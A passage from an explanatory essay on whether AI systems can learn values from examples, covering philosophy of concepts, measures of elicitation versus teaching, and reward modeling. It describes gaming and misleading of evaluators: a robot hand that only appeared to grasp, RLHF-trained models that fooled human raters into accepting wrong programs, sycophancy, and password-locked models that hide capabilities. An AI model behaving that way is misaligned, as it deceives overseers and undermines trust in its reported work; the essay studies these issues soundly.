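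The proof assumes a reasonable programming language because, as in Goodman's problem, one could always invent a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible account is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. For instance, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

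They conclude that a system needs assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they call normative assumptions. People often agree about what someone wants and where that person has gone wrong, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. But a learner could make such an assumption without recognizing tact or any other particular value. For example, it could assume that people usually act in ways that serve their wants, which would count against the last row.

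### Whether values have a shape

In 1981, John McDowell gave a reason to think that value concepts may be hard to learn from outside. Two acts cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some other way, but he argued that there may be no way to group just the acts a value term covers without using the term itself. Philosophers call this idea *shapelessness*. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen quotes Margaret Little's example of cruelty. It can be cruel to kick a dog, tease someone who is easily hurt or leave a person off a guest list, but causing pain during a spinal tap is not cruel. Little thinks nobody can say what the cruel acts have in common without the concept of cruelty. Debbie Roberts adds that if they could be grouped another way, an outsider could learn to apply "cruel" as insiders do without engaging with their values, which she finds implausible.

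A network that learns from labeled remarks seems to be such an outsider. But the philosophers Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that nobody could learn a shapeless concept. Their essay *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) begins with someone who hears that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. The person judges it right after learning that breaking the promise saved a life, then wrong again after learning that it cost many more lives. People learn moral words from a limited number of cases like this and then apply the words to new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith infer that the cases must contain some pattern that a finite learner can learn.

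They also think shapelessness conflicts with the platitude that words apply to things because of how things are. *Shapelessness and predication* finds this objection less compelling than it first appears, and defends shapelessness against it without trying to prove that morality is shapeless. A defender of shapelessness can say that cruel acts really are alike, in being cruel. But children start with sights and sounds, as a network starts with text, and learn to sort acts reasonably well, so something finite in them must get from those inputs to a verdict about cruelty. The pattern it relies on might be much too complicated to put into words, but Väyrynen notes that such complexity would not make cruelty shapeless, because shapelessness is a claim about what is possible in principle.

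Väyrynen himself replies that this problem is not peculiar to values. "Horse" and "red" are notoriously difficult to define in other terms, and "painful" may be impossible to define without using the idea of pain. Networks still learn to recognize horses, so the lack of a definition would not by itself prevent them from learning to recognize cruelty. Language models also give some evidence against Roberts. The pretrained models that Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei tested could be brought to match crowdworkers' judgments about most everyday conduct. But these models learned from text by people who use these concepts in earnest, so they are not pure outsiders.

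McDowell thought that moral understanding could be learned. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), philosophers who, like him, compare moral knowledge to perception think that people develop the necessary sensibilities through experience and upbringing. He held that even continuing a number series depends on inclinations that people acquire when they are taught the rule. On that view, teaching supplies examples and also changes the learner's inductive bias. Some philosophers who doubt that morality follows exceptionless principles add that moral wisdom may be a wide-ranging skill that can still fail in completely new circumstances.

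### Cases that no label covers

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky worried mainly about utterly new circumstances. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed training machines to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the values of more powerful machines. Yudkowsky predicted that such a machine would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard objected that a machine better than any human at recognition would not make such a crude mistake.

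Yudkowsky answered that nothing in the training pictures makes it a mistake to count microscopic smiley faces as smiles. If the positive examples are smiles and the negative ones are frowns, cats, a boat and a car, a rule that includes microscopic smiley faces fits the examples as well as one that excludes them. People reject the smiley faces because they don't want a galaxy full of them, but that preference did not affect the labels.

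His example of life support is more convincing. Pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece would not help a system decide whether it is murder to switch off the life support of a patient with severe brain damage. Nobody was on life support then, so the considerations that matter now did not affect how the pictures were labeled.

Robert Miles argues in *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* that how people extend their concepts to very strange situations depends on what they value. This applies even to concepts that seem purely factual. "Is this person alive?" looked like a plain question of fact until ventilators could keep people breathing after their brains had stopped working. Understanding people's present concepts perfectly would not be enough to predict how they will revise them. This is a problem for schemes in which a system only reports the facts about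 a plan and people judge it by their own values, because the system may need those values to know what people would count as the facts.

These arguments are strong against a system that learns from a narrow set of labels, but weaker against one that has read much of what people have written, including decades of debate about life support. Such a system has evidence of how people revise their concepts as well as of the concepts themselves. Neural networks also now play chess extremely well, though Yudkowsky ridiculed the idea of making a chess program by training one on won and lost games. Chess differs from new moral cases, however, because nobody disputes who won a game. In a new moral case there may be no verdict to learn yet, and Yudkowsky says that people would have to argue about many such cases before they knew what they thought. The teachers don't recognize the right answer in those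 cases either, so the difficulty isn't limited to learners that lack the value.

### Whether learners arrive at the same concepts

The researcher John Wentworth has a more hopeful hypothesis, that the world makes some concepts, which he calls *natural abstractions*, so useful that very different learners converge on them. Wentworth and Lorell observe in *Natural Latents* (2025) that babies learn new words from only a handful of examples, so they must have ruled out nearly all the possible meanings before they hear the word. Separately trained neural networks also seem to develop similar internal representations.

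Wentworth and Lorell prove when one learner's concept is certain to be translatable into another's. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each uses some internal variable that explains everything the two sets have to do with each other. Alice can be sure that her variable is computable from Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers meets two conditions:

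- *Mediation*: once the variable is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone is enough to work out the variable, and so is X₂ alone.

Temperature meets both conditions for two well-separated portions of a gas that has settled to an even temperature. Alice can work out the temperature from either portion, and once she knows it, she can learn nothing about the movements of the molecules in one portion from those in the other. Bob's variable has to contain whatever information the portions share, which includes the temperature. Redundancy is necessary because Bob might use X₁ or X₂ as his variable, and Alice's variable has to be computable from either. The result still holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

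Variables of this kind do not always exist. Wentworth claims that the things people value are natural abstractions, but he is agnostic about whether human values themselves are. Honesty might qualify, since a lie often leaves traces in records, later events and what other witnesses say. But looking honest might also qualify, because each of several labelers' reactions could reveal it. In CoinRun, "coin" and "right" are both natural concepts, and the agent still went right instead of to the coin. Convergence would leave a learner with far fewer rivals like grue, but some of the most troublesome rivals are natural concepts.

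In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth estimated about a 10% chance that ordinary progress in deep learning would produce an aligned AI without any special method. He thought it fairly likely that a powerful system trained to predict the world would come to represent what people value, but he was much less confident that later training on imperfect labels would lead the system to act on that representation.

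## Measuring whether training taught something or drew it out

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on remarks labeled tactful or tactless, and its accuracy at telling them apart rises from 50% to 93%. The training may have taught the model to recognize tact, or it may have drawn out an ability the model had already picked up from text. Someone who believes training can only draw things out will say the second happened. Testing that claim requires a way to distinguish teaching from drawing out that doesn't assume the answer.

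### Equal scores, different models

A model's score before training doesn't reliably show whether training taught it something or drew out what it already had. A model may do no better than chance at sorting tactful remarks from tactless ones because it lacks the concept of tact, or because it has the concept and doesn't apply it. On everyday moral questions, Llama-3.1-8B evidently had the concepts but didn't apply them.

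*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well when prompted in the usual way. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do the task well. A prompt that supplies the capability itself, such as one containing a French–English dictionary in a translation test, doesn't count. Since nobody can try every prompt, a low score never proves that a capability is absent.

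Two models with the same score on a skill can need very different amounts of data to learn it, depending on whether they had learned it before. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained some models on chess games but never on how to reply when the king is in check. Other models learned to reply to check and then lost the skill, either because the researchers stopped training it or because they trained it away. The researchers then trained both groups on replies to check, comparing models that started out giving the same probability to legal moves. The models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times as much data as those that had lost it.

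Marosi and Antal also compared pairs of training runs that started near the lowest possible score, across several kinds of task. The starting score correctly predicted which run would need more data in 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. A measure based on the model's general progress on the rest of its training data predicted this correctly in 85% of pairs.

We also can't tell from the score after training whether the training taught the model something or drew it out, since a model can reach 93% either way. The two cases should differ in how much information the training had to supply. This applies the idea that a learner can possess a concept to a degree, and researchers have proposed two ways to measure it in language models.

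### The shortest program that does the task

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure information by the length of computer programs. A task *T* consists of a range of inputs, such as grade-school math problems, and a rule for scoring the outputs. After fixing a target score, say 90% of problems solved, they define three quantities:

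- C(*T*), the *task complexity*, is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target with no outside help.
- C(*T* | model) is the length of the shortest program that reaches it when the program can also use the model's weights.
- C(*T*) − C(*T* | model) is the information the model contains about the task.

A program written from scratch to solve math problems has to interpret English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic, so it is presumably very long. If a pretrained model can already do most of this, a program that uses the model can be very short.

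The researchers built three kinds of such programs, containing either a prompt, training examples with instructions for fine-tuning the model on them, or a small set of extra weights to add to the model. They compressed the prompts and examples using the model, so text that the model predicts well adds little to a program's length. Standard software libraries don't count toward that length.

Before adaptation, the three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes brought it to 78.4%, and much longer programs did not do substantially better. On English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised the smaller Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard 100-point scale.

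The researchers also compared models at different stages of training. With random weights, Olmo3-7B solved at most 1.1% of the math problems, whatever program they gave it. After pretraining, its best result was 67.6%, but reaching it took a program of about 5 million bits, or 625 kilobytes. After *post-training*, which trains the model further to follow instructions and solve problems, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference because the model was already close to its best.

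The network with random weights could reach weights that solve most of the problems, since training later found them. But none of the programs produced such weights, so in this case pretraining had to teach what fine-tuning could then elicit.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so each program that researchers find gives only an upper bound. Finding a short program proves that the model lacked little, but when researchers find only a long one, a much shorter one may still exist. SmolLM3, another of the models, reached its best math score only with a program of about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes, which is roughly the size of all its weights. Yet the whole math training set takes up only about 30 million bits, and a program could in principle store the data and repeat the training, so the shortest program is probably far smaller.

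C(*T*) is even harder to estimate, because it requires the best program that uses no pretrained model at all. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore define the information a model contains but do not measure it. Their comparison of models before and after post-training is also hard to interpret. Post-training included the practice data for both the math and the instruction-following tests, so it may have taught some of what it appeared only to make accessible.

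### Counting the bits that training supplies

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) compute their measure from the training run. They explain it with a story about Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model. Bob has a list of remarks without labels, and Alice sends him the labels one at a time. She uses a code based on the model's current predictions, in which a label with predicted probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. After each label, both train their copies on it in the same way.

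The total cost is the sum of the model's losses, each taken just before training on that example. Part of this cost does not reflect learning, because even the finished model can't predict every label with certainty. Subtracting that part gives the *excess description length*:

excess description length = sum of losses before training on each example − *n* × final loss on new examples

Here *n* is the number of examples. Suppose a model's losses on four remarks are 1.0, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 bits, and its final loss on new remarks is 0.1. Then the training supplied

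(1.0 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1) − 4 × 0.1 = 1.2 bits

A second model also starts at 1.0 and finishes at 0.1, but it needs 1,000 remarks, with an average loss of 0.6 along the way:

1,000 × 0.6 − 1,000 × 0.1 = 500 bits

A loss of 1.0 bit means the model is only guessing, and a loss of 0.1 means it gives the right label a probability of about 93%. The two models have the same loss before training and the same loss after it, but one absorbed more than 400 times as much information. The numbers are invented, but 1.2 bits is about what it takes to indicate which of two or three familiar concepts a developer means, and far too little to convey a new one.

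The measure doesn't count memorization as learning. A model can memorize 1,000 random labels, but its loss on new remarks stays at 1.0, so the excess is 1,000 − 1,000 = 0, as it should be for random labels.

The number of bits per example should also change differently in the two cases as the training set grows. In elicitation it falls, because the first few examples produce nearly all the improvement. The four remarks above average 0.3 bits each, but if training had stopped after the first remark with a loss of 0.4 on new ones, the average would have been 0.6. In teaching it may rise at first, because a task with many parts can stay hard to predict until the model has seen most of the parts, so early examples seem to contribute almost nothing.

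Donoway and colleagues argue that a single yes-or-no label can be enough to settle which of many rules applies. If a model gives equal probability to 1,024 rules and only one of them predicts the label that arrives, the label carries log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information and eliminates every other rule. Labels this informative are rare, but a full sample answer contains many words, each of which can eliminate some rules.

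The companion paper, *Bits That Count*, applied the measure to real models on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and in many cases a few bits from one example were enough to reach a large share of a model's best performance. In the most persuasive experiment, Donoway and colleagues first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with its usual sign, so they knew it was there to elicit. A later task that would have required teaching then required only elicitation, and the information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

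*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a related experiment in which training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of weights. At 32 bits each, 100 weights hold at most 3,200 bits, so they can hardly store a new skill, but they can redirect a model with billions of other weights toward a skill it already has.

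Excess description length depends on the training method. A different step size changes the losses during training, and a different order of examples can too. A poor method can make elicitation look like teaching, so comparisons are fair only when the method stays the same. Learning the answer format can also distort the result, so Donoway and colleagues advise counting only the answers themselves.

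### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can test these ideas on models whose training history they control. Greenblatt and colleagues hid capabilities in models by training them to do their best when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Without the password, these *password-locked* models looked incompetent at programming or math. The researchers then fine-tuned them on good answers, again without the password, to see how much of the hidden performance returned.

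On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden capability. Multiple-choice tasks took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each one carries little information. Demonstrations from one area of math also restored performance in the others. A later study, *The Elicitation Game*, hid capabilities more thoroughly, and on a programming task only fine-tuning recovered them.

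The locked models may have been unusually easy to unlock, since the researchers had first trained them to do the hidden task especially well. In most of the experiments, the researchers also added the lock to a finished model. When they trained small models with the lock in place from the start, unlocking took two to four times as much data, though still not much.

The opposite check uses models that were never trained on a subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on potentially dangerous biology from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models did about as well as others on unrelated subjects. They resisted learning the missing subject even when fine-tuned on 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) about it. Models that had learned the subject and then had that knowledge suppressed resisted less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

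So hidden knowledge returns quickly and missing knowledge returns slowly, as the measures predict. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.055% of these models' pretraining data. Marosi and Antal cut the programming language Rust to 3% of its usual share of the training text for a 7-billion-weight model. After they restored the full text, the model closed half of the accuracy gap with 2.1% of the data that an unfiltered model had needed from scratch. Before that, it had already been trained on plenty of text about other programming languages.

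The chess models show that a system can have part of a skill. One of the models that had never trained on replies to check put about half its probability on illegal moves that ignored the check. Among the legal replies, however, it gave the highest probability to the human player's move in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% by chance. Training on the rest of chess had taught it which legal replies were good, but not that it had to respond to the check.

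To test whether such a model would learn any new rule quickly, Marosi and Antal made one up by scrambling the labels of the moves. Models starting from random weights needed almost exactly the same amount of data to learn either rule, but the partly trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the scrambled rule as for the real one. Their head start was therefore specific to the real rule.

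The amount of data needed for learning can also mislead in the other direction. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical text out of pretraining and also repeatedly trained the model to get worse at predicting such text. The model then needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning data to match an unfiltered model on medical papers as a model trained with filtering alone. A model may therefore need a lot of data because something in it obstructs the learning, and not only because it lacks the knowledge.

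Together these results suggest that there is no sharp line between eliciting a competence and teaching it. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) provides similar evidence. In fine-tuning, models learned medical terms with 100% accuracy when they already showed traces of knowing them, compared with 60% when they showed none.

### Whether post-training is superficial

The idea that fine-tuning adds little became popular in 2023 with *LIMA*, a paper by Chunting Zhou and colleagues. They turned a pretrained model into a good assistant with only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. They proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learned almost entirely during pre-training," while later training teaches it which style and format to use. This is close to a modern version of the old objection, except that it locates the earlier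 learning in pre-training.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) argue in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* that the hypothesis is an oversimplification. They fine-tuned models on sets of up to 10,000 examples and sorted the mistakes. Errors of format mostly disappeared after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but errors of reasoning kept declining with more examples. They also fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on *LIMA*'s 1,000 general examples and another on 1,000 math problems. The math-trained model solved 46.5% of the test problems, compared with 14.7% for the *LIMA*-trained model. But when GPT-4o judged which answers were better, it preferred the *LIMA*-trained model's 84.4% of the time and the math-trained model's 0.24%. Studies that rely on such judgments can easily conclude, wrongly, that a model needed only a change of style.

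Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis, as they define it, is only that pretrained models can reach strong performance on many difficult tasks with little added information. Olmo3-32B reached 72.2% with about half a kilobyte of instructions, which supports this. The hypothesis doesn't require a few examples to produce the best possible performance, so it is compatible with the steady improvement from more data in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments.

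Most of this disagreement is about the word "superficial." Both sides can accept that a little data gives a capable model most of its improvement on familiar tasks, and that more data improves it further. The stronger claim, that all knowledge comes from pretraining, is harder to defend. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that models can learn and use facts about news events that happened after pretraining ended, so later training can't have merely drawn those facts out.

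### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

A similar dispute concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Developers use it heavily to improve reasoning. It can reward a good answer only after the model has produced one, which is a reason to suspect that it only draws out abilities the model already has. In experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, reinforcement learning unlocked most of the models' hidden programming ability but did much worse on math, where the locked model's visible answers were so bad that there was little to reward.

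In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared how many problems models could solve before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models caught up and often overtook them when given many. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training mostly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce.

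Critics have answered in two ways. In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported that a model trained for much longer, on more varied tasks, solved some problems that the original model could not solve in any number of attempts. Xumeng Wen and colleagues argued the same year that a model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right answer through bad reasoning. When they counted only answers with sound reasoning, the trained models did better than the originals.

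The size of the model also matters. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on just 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, brought out much of the reasoning performance of a model with 32 billion weights. Versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights gained little or got worse. It seems the large model could already reason this way and the small ones could not. However, the researchers started from versions that had already been post-trained, so the ability may not have come from pretraining alone.

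Part of the dispute is again about where to draw a line. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts before training and half the time afterward, one can say that it had the ability all along or that training gave it a usable one. Problems that the original model fails on every attempt are a better test, but no finite number of failures proves that it would never succeed. Excess description length can't yet settle the matter, because Donoway and colleagues define it for training on given examples but not for reinforcement learning.

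### Competence is not disposition

Both measures concern how well a system performs a task, but a system may perform a task well on request without being disposed to do it unasked. Suppose a dozen words of instruction are enough to make a model reply tactfully. The task complexity is then tiny, but the instruction does not change the model's weights, and the model may become tactless again once the instruction is removed.

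There is also some evidence that filtering training data affects dispositions differently from knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that removing biology text gave lasting protection, but that models whose developers had filtered out toxic and harmful text were not consistently harder to fine-tune toward harmful behavior. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, which require no such knowledge.

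For the same reason, needing little information to train a model is weaker evidence of elicitation when a developer is trying to instill a value. If a model can already simulate a tactful character and a boorish one, and is equally likely to act as either, one bit is enough to choose between them. The model may then become reliably tactful, which is a new disposition even though training added no new competence.

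## Reward modeling: learning to judge from human comparisons

A developer who wants a tactful assistant can first train a reward model to score remarks as human judges would, then train the assistant, a second model, to produce remarks that score well. This second step has to make the assistant disposed to tact. The old objection applies most directly to the reward model, because that model has to learn to recognize tact from people's verdicts.

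### From verdicts to scores

People find it much easier to compare two outputs consistently than to give each one a consistent mark out of ten. So the method begins by showing someone two outputs, A and B, and asking which is better. The reward model gives them scores, *r*A and *r*B, and a formula turns the scores into the probability that the person prefers A:

P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

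If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that a person prefers A is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this model of comparisons in 1952. Chess ratings are used in a similar way to predict the winner of a game.

The loss is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. If the person prefers A, the loss is 0.31, and training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the person prefers B, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores in the opposite direction about 2.7 times as hard. The model learns the scores that best account for people's choices, without anyone telling it what score an output should get.

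The finished reward model then scores answers in place of the person, and it can score far more of them than people could. The developer can have the second model write many answers and keep the one with the highest score, which is called *best-of-n*, or use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

### A robot that learned to do backflips

The cleanest test of the objection dates from 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do backflips (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*). The reward network had only two layers of 64 units, and it had no pretraining on text or video from which it could have learned what a backflip is.

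Three processes ran at the same time. Hopper practiced, and reinforcement learning adjusted its behavior to earn more reward from the network. The program picked pairs of clips from this practice, each between one and two seconds long, and a person said which clip was closer to a backflip. Training adjusted the reward network to fit all the judgments collected so far. The researchers ran several copies of the network and asked mostly about pairs on which the copies disagreed.

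After 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could repeatedly flip backward and land upright. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot had practiced for about 70 simulated hours by then. The clips people judged add up to about 45 minutes, so the network scored nearly all of that practice without anyone watching.

The researchers judged the clips, and they could recognize a backflip. The network needed only a setting of its weights that fit their judgments and a training process that could find it. At first it could not tell a better attempt from a worse one, but after training it scored new attempts well enough for Hopper to learn from them. So it did not have to be able to identify what made a clip count as a backflip before it could learn from the researchers' judgments.

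The backflip is a simple concept, but learning it from comparisons is enough to refute the objection that nobody can learn any concept this way, however simple or narrow. The researchers also wrote a reward formula for backflips by hand, in about two hours, and it fits on one line. It mainly rewards backward rotation, with a little extra for height, and the resulting flips were less elegant than the ones learned from comparisons. Tact is presumably much harder to compute. The network had also dealt only with Hopper's body, so it would have been useless for judging a gymnast.

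A reward network can learn only what its hypothesis space includes. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports teaching Hopper a harder trick, the double backflip, from 300 human comparisons. A reward function that scored each moment separately failed. Counting rotations was outside its hypothesis space, because the count depends on what happened earlier. A network that took the sequence into account succeeded.

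### Starting from a language model

Developers usually build a reward model for an assistant from an existing language model. They add an output that gives a single number, then train the model on comparisons. The language model was already trained on a great deal of text about people being helpful or cruel.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) tested how much of human preference can already be read from a language model's internal state. It used a *linear probe*, which classifies answers as preferred or rejected from a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgments about which answers are more helpful or harmless, a probe trained on 500 labeled pairs picked the preferred answer 57% to 62% of the time. For comparison, human annotators agree with one another only about 63%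 of the time. Probes did about as well on models that had only been pretrained as on models that had also had preference training. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports a similar figure, about 61%, for a probe on a different model.

When Galatolo and Beloucif asked instruction-trained models directly which answer was better, even a model with 14 billion weights did no better than chance on HH-RLHF. The models seem to have represented something about people's preferences that they could not use when asked. A probe this weak might be relying on something superficial, such as length, so it doesn't prove that the models had a concept of helpfulness. Memorized verdicts are a less likely explanation, because Llama 2 came out months before the Nectar dataset, and a probe on Llama 2 still picked the preferred answer in Nectar 78% of the time.

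The objector has a point about these models. If 500 comparisons are enough to find most of the signal, they mostly elicit something the model learned in pretraining. Yet developers use far more data. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) lists reward models trained on 80,000, 2.4 million and 15 million pairs. Developers probably use this much more because assistants have to answer a wide range of questions and raters often disagree than because the models lack the basic concepts.

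Reward models also inherit leanings that nobody chose. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one built from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. They had each model score every entry in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love," and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom."

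To see how much preference data changes this, Christian and colleagues trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. They compared how the models ranked words about relationships, such as "family," with words about individual achievement, such as "success." The gap between the Gemma and Llama versions was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. Larger datasets left a smaller gap, and about 100,000 comparisons seemed necessary to mitigate it. But reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Gemma and Llama reward models differed strikingly even after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team had used a method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities.

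One-word answers are an unusual test, and the preference data may have contained little relevant to them. Pretraining determined the model's judgments on questions the comparisons left open.

A reward model's skills can also depend on the model it is built from. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several starting models on different sets of comparisons. The choice of comparisons affected how well the reward models judged factual accuracy and safety, but for math the starting model mattered far more. Reward models built on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights beat those built on Llama models ten times the size, because Qwen was already good at math. Comparisons taught Hopper's network to recognize backflips, but in practice they may do little to give a reward model a difficult skill it lacks.

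Preference training can also make some preferences harder to detect in a model's internal states. Galatolo and Beloucif studied PRISM, a dataset of judgments from people in many countries. In a pretrained model, the answers these people preferred produced noticeably different internal states, on average, from the answers they rejected. After standard preference training, the difference shrank or disappeared. A model trained on one population's preferences may therefore be a poor judge for another.

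### Learning what raters approve of

A reward model learns from what people approve of, which isn't always what they value. For example, people may approve of an answer that only looks honest. OpenAI reported an early case in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers kept the learning method the same and solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth and recognize a real grasp.

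Giving evaluators that kind of help is harder with long answers or computer programs. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares language models before and after this kind of training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). On programming tasks, human approval rose by 14.3 percentage points while correctness barely improved. The evaluators' error rate went up from 31.3% to 45.7%, mostly because they accepted more wrong programs.

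Something similar may explain why assistants flatter people. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that some forms of agreeing with the user get stronger after preference training, perhaps because raters like answers that take their side. It notes that researchers often can't tell whether the learned reward, the optimization method or a combination is responsible.

### Moving away from the compared cases

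Even when people judge every comparison correctly, a reward model can be wrong about outputs unlike the ones they compared. Christiano and colleagues showed this by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. In the video game Pong, an agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. The early comparisons had captured only part of what the game rewards, and as the agent improved, it reached situations that the reward network had not been trained to evaluate.

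Language models have a similar problem. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model could score well on their benchmark and still lead to poor results in reinforcement learning. Results dropped significantly when the reward model and the model being trained were built from different starting models, or when the comparisons used to train the reward model covered different kinds of prompts from those used in reinforcement learning.

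Optimization makes these errors worse because it searches for outputs with high scores, and some outputs score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed a true score to compare with the learned one, so they used a large reward model in place of the human judge. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, then optimized answers against the smaller models' scores. The large model's score at first rose along with the learned score, then fell while the learned score kept rising.

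For best-of-n, a simple formula fits the true score:

true score = *d* × (α − β*d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far optimization has moved the answers from what the original model would have written. For best-of-n the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and how much data it had. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, choosing the best of 10 answers improves the true score by 0.83. The improvement peaks at 1.00 with about 150 answers and falls to 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues fit the formula to results for up to 1,000 answers and then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

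More comparisons help, but slowly. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and beyond that point more data improved the true score and reduced over-optimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how quickly the benefit can grow. They treat the true scores of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with spread σ, and prove that

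gain in true score ≤ σ × √(2 × min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

where *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The data term has a simple explanation. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, so they say nothing about the rest, and the best of *N* draws from a bell curve improves only about as fast as √(2 ln *N*). The formula also suggests that developers should let *K* grow only as fast as the logarithm of the data. If *K* grows faster, they risk over-optimizing.

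Aouad and colleagues tested this with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model as the judge. The highest true score they could reach grew roughly as the square root of ln *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, the 500-fold increase in data across this range would raise the gain by only about 40%. For the smallest reward model, growth proportional to ln *M* fit almost equally well, so the exact curve is uncertain, but the returns clearly diminish.

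Errors in a reward model do damage when they favor the outputs that optimization is likely to find. Other errors can be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same amount to every true score. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks answers perfectly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm.

### What the source of the verdicts must recognize

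Hopper's reward network is a counterexample to the premise that a learner must already recognize a concept to learn it from examples. But if the people making the comparisons couldn't tell a backflip from a fall, their judgments would have had nothing to do with backflips, and the network would have learned something else or nothing. The objection is reasonable if it requires prior recognition from whoever supplies the labels.

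This demand is weaker than the one Socrates made of Meno. The people who taught Hopper didn't need a definition of a backflip or the ability to demonstrate one in Hopper's body. Christiano and colleagues designed the method for tasks that people can recognize but not necessarily demonstrate. The verdicts don't have to be very reliable either. In one of Aouad and colleagues' tests, the reward models still improved with more data when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. Errors that consistently favor the same kind of bad answer, such as the smooth lies that fool a labeler, are much more damaging.

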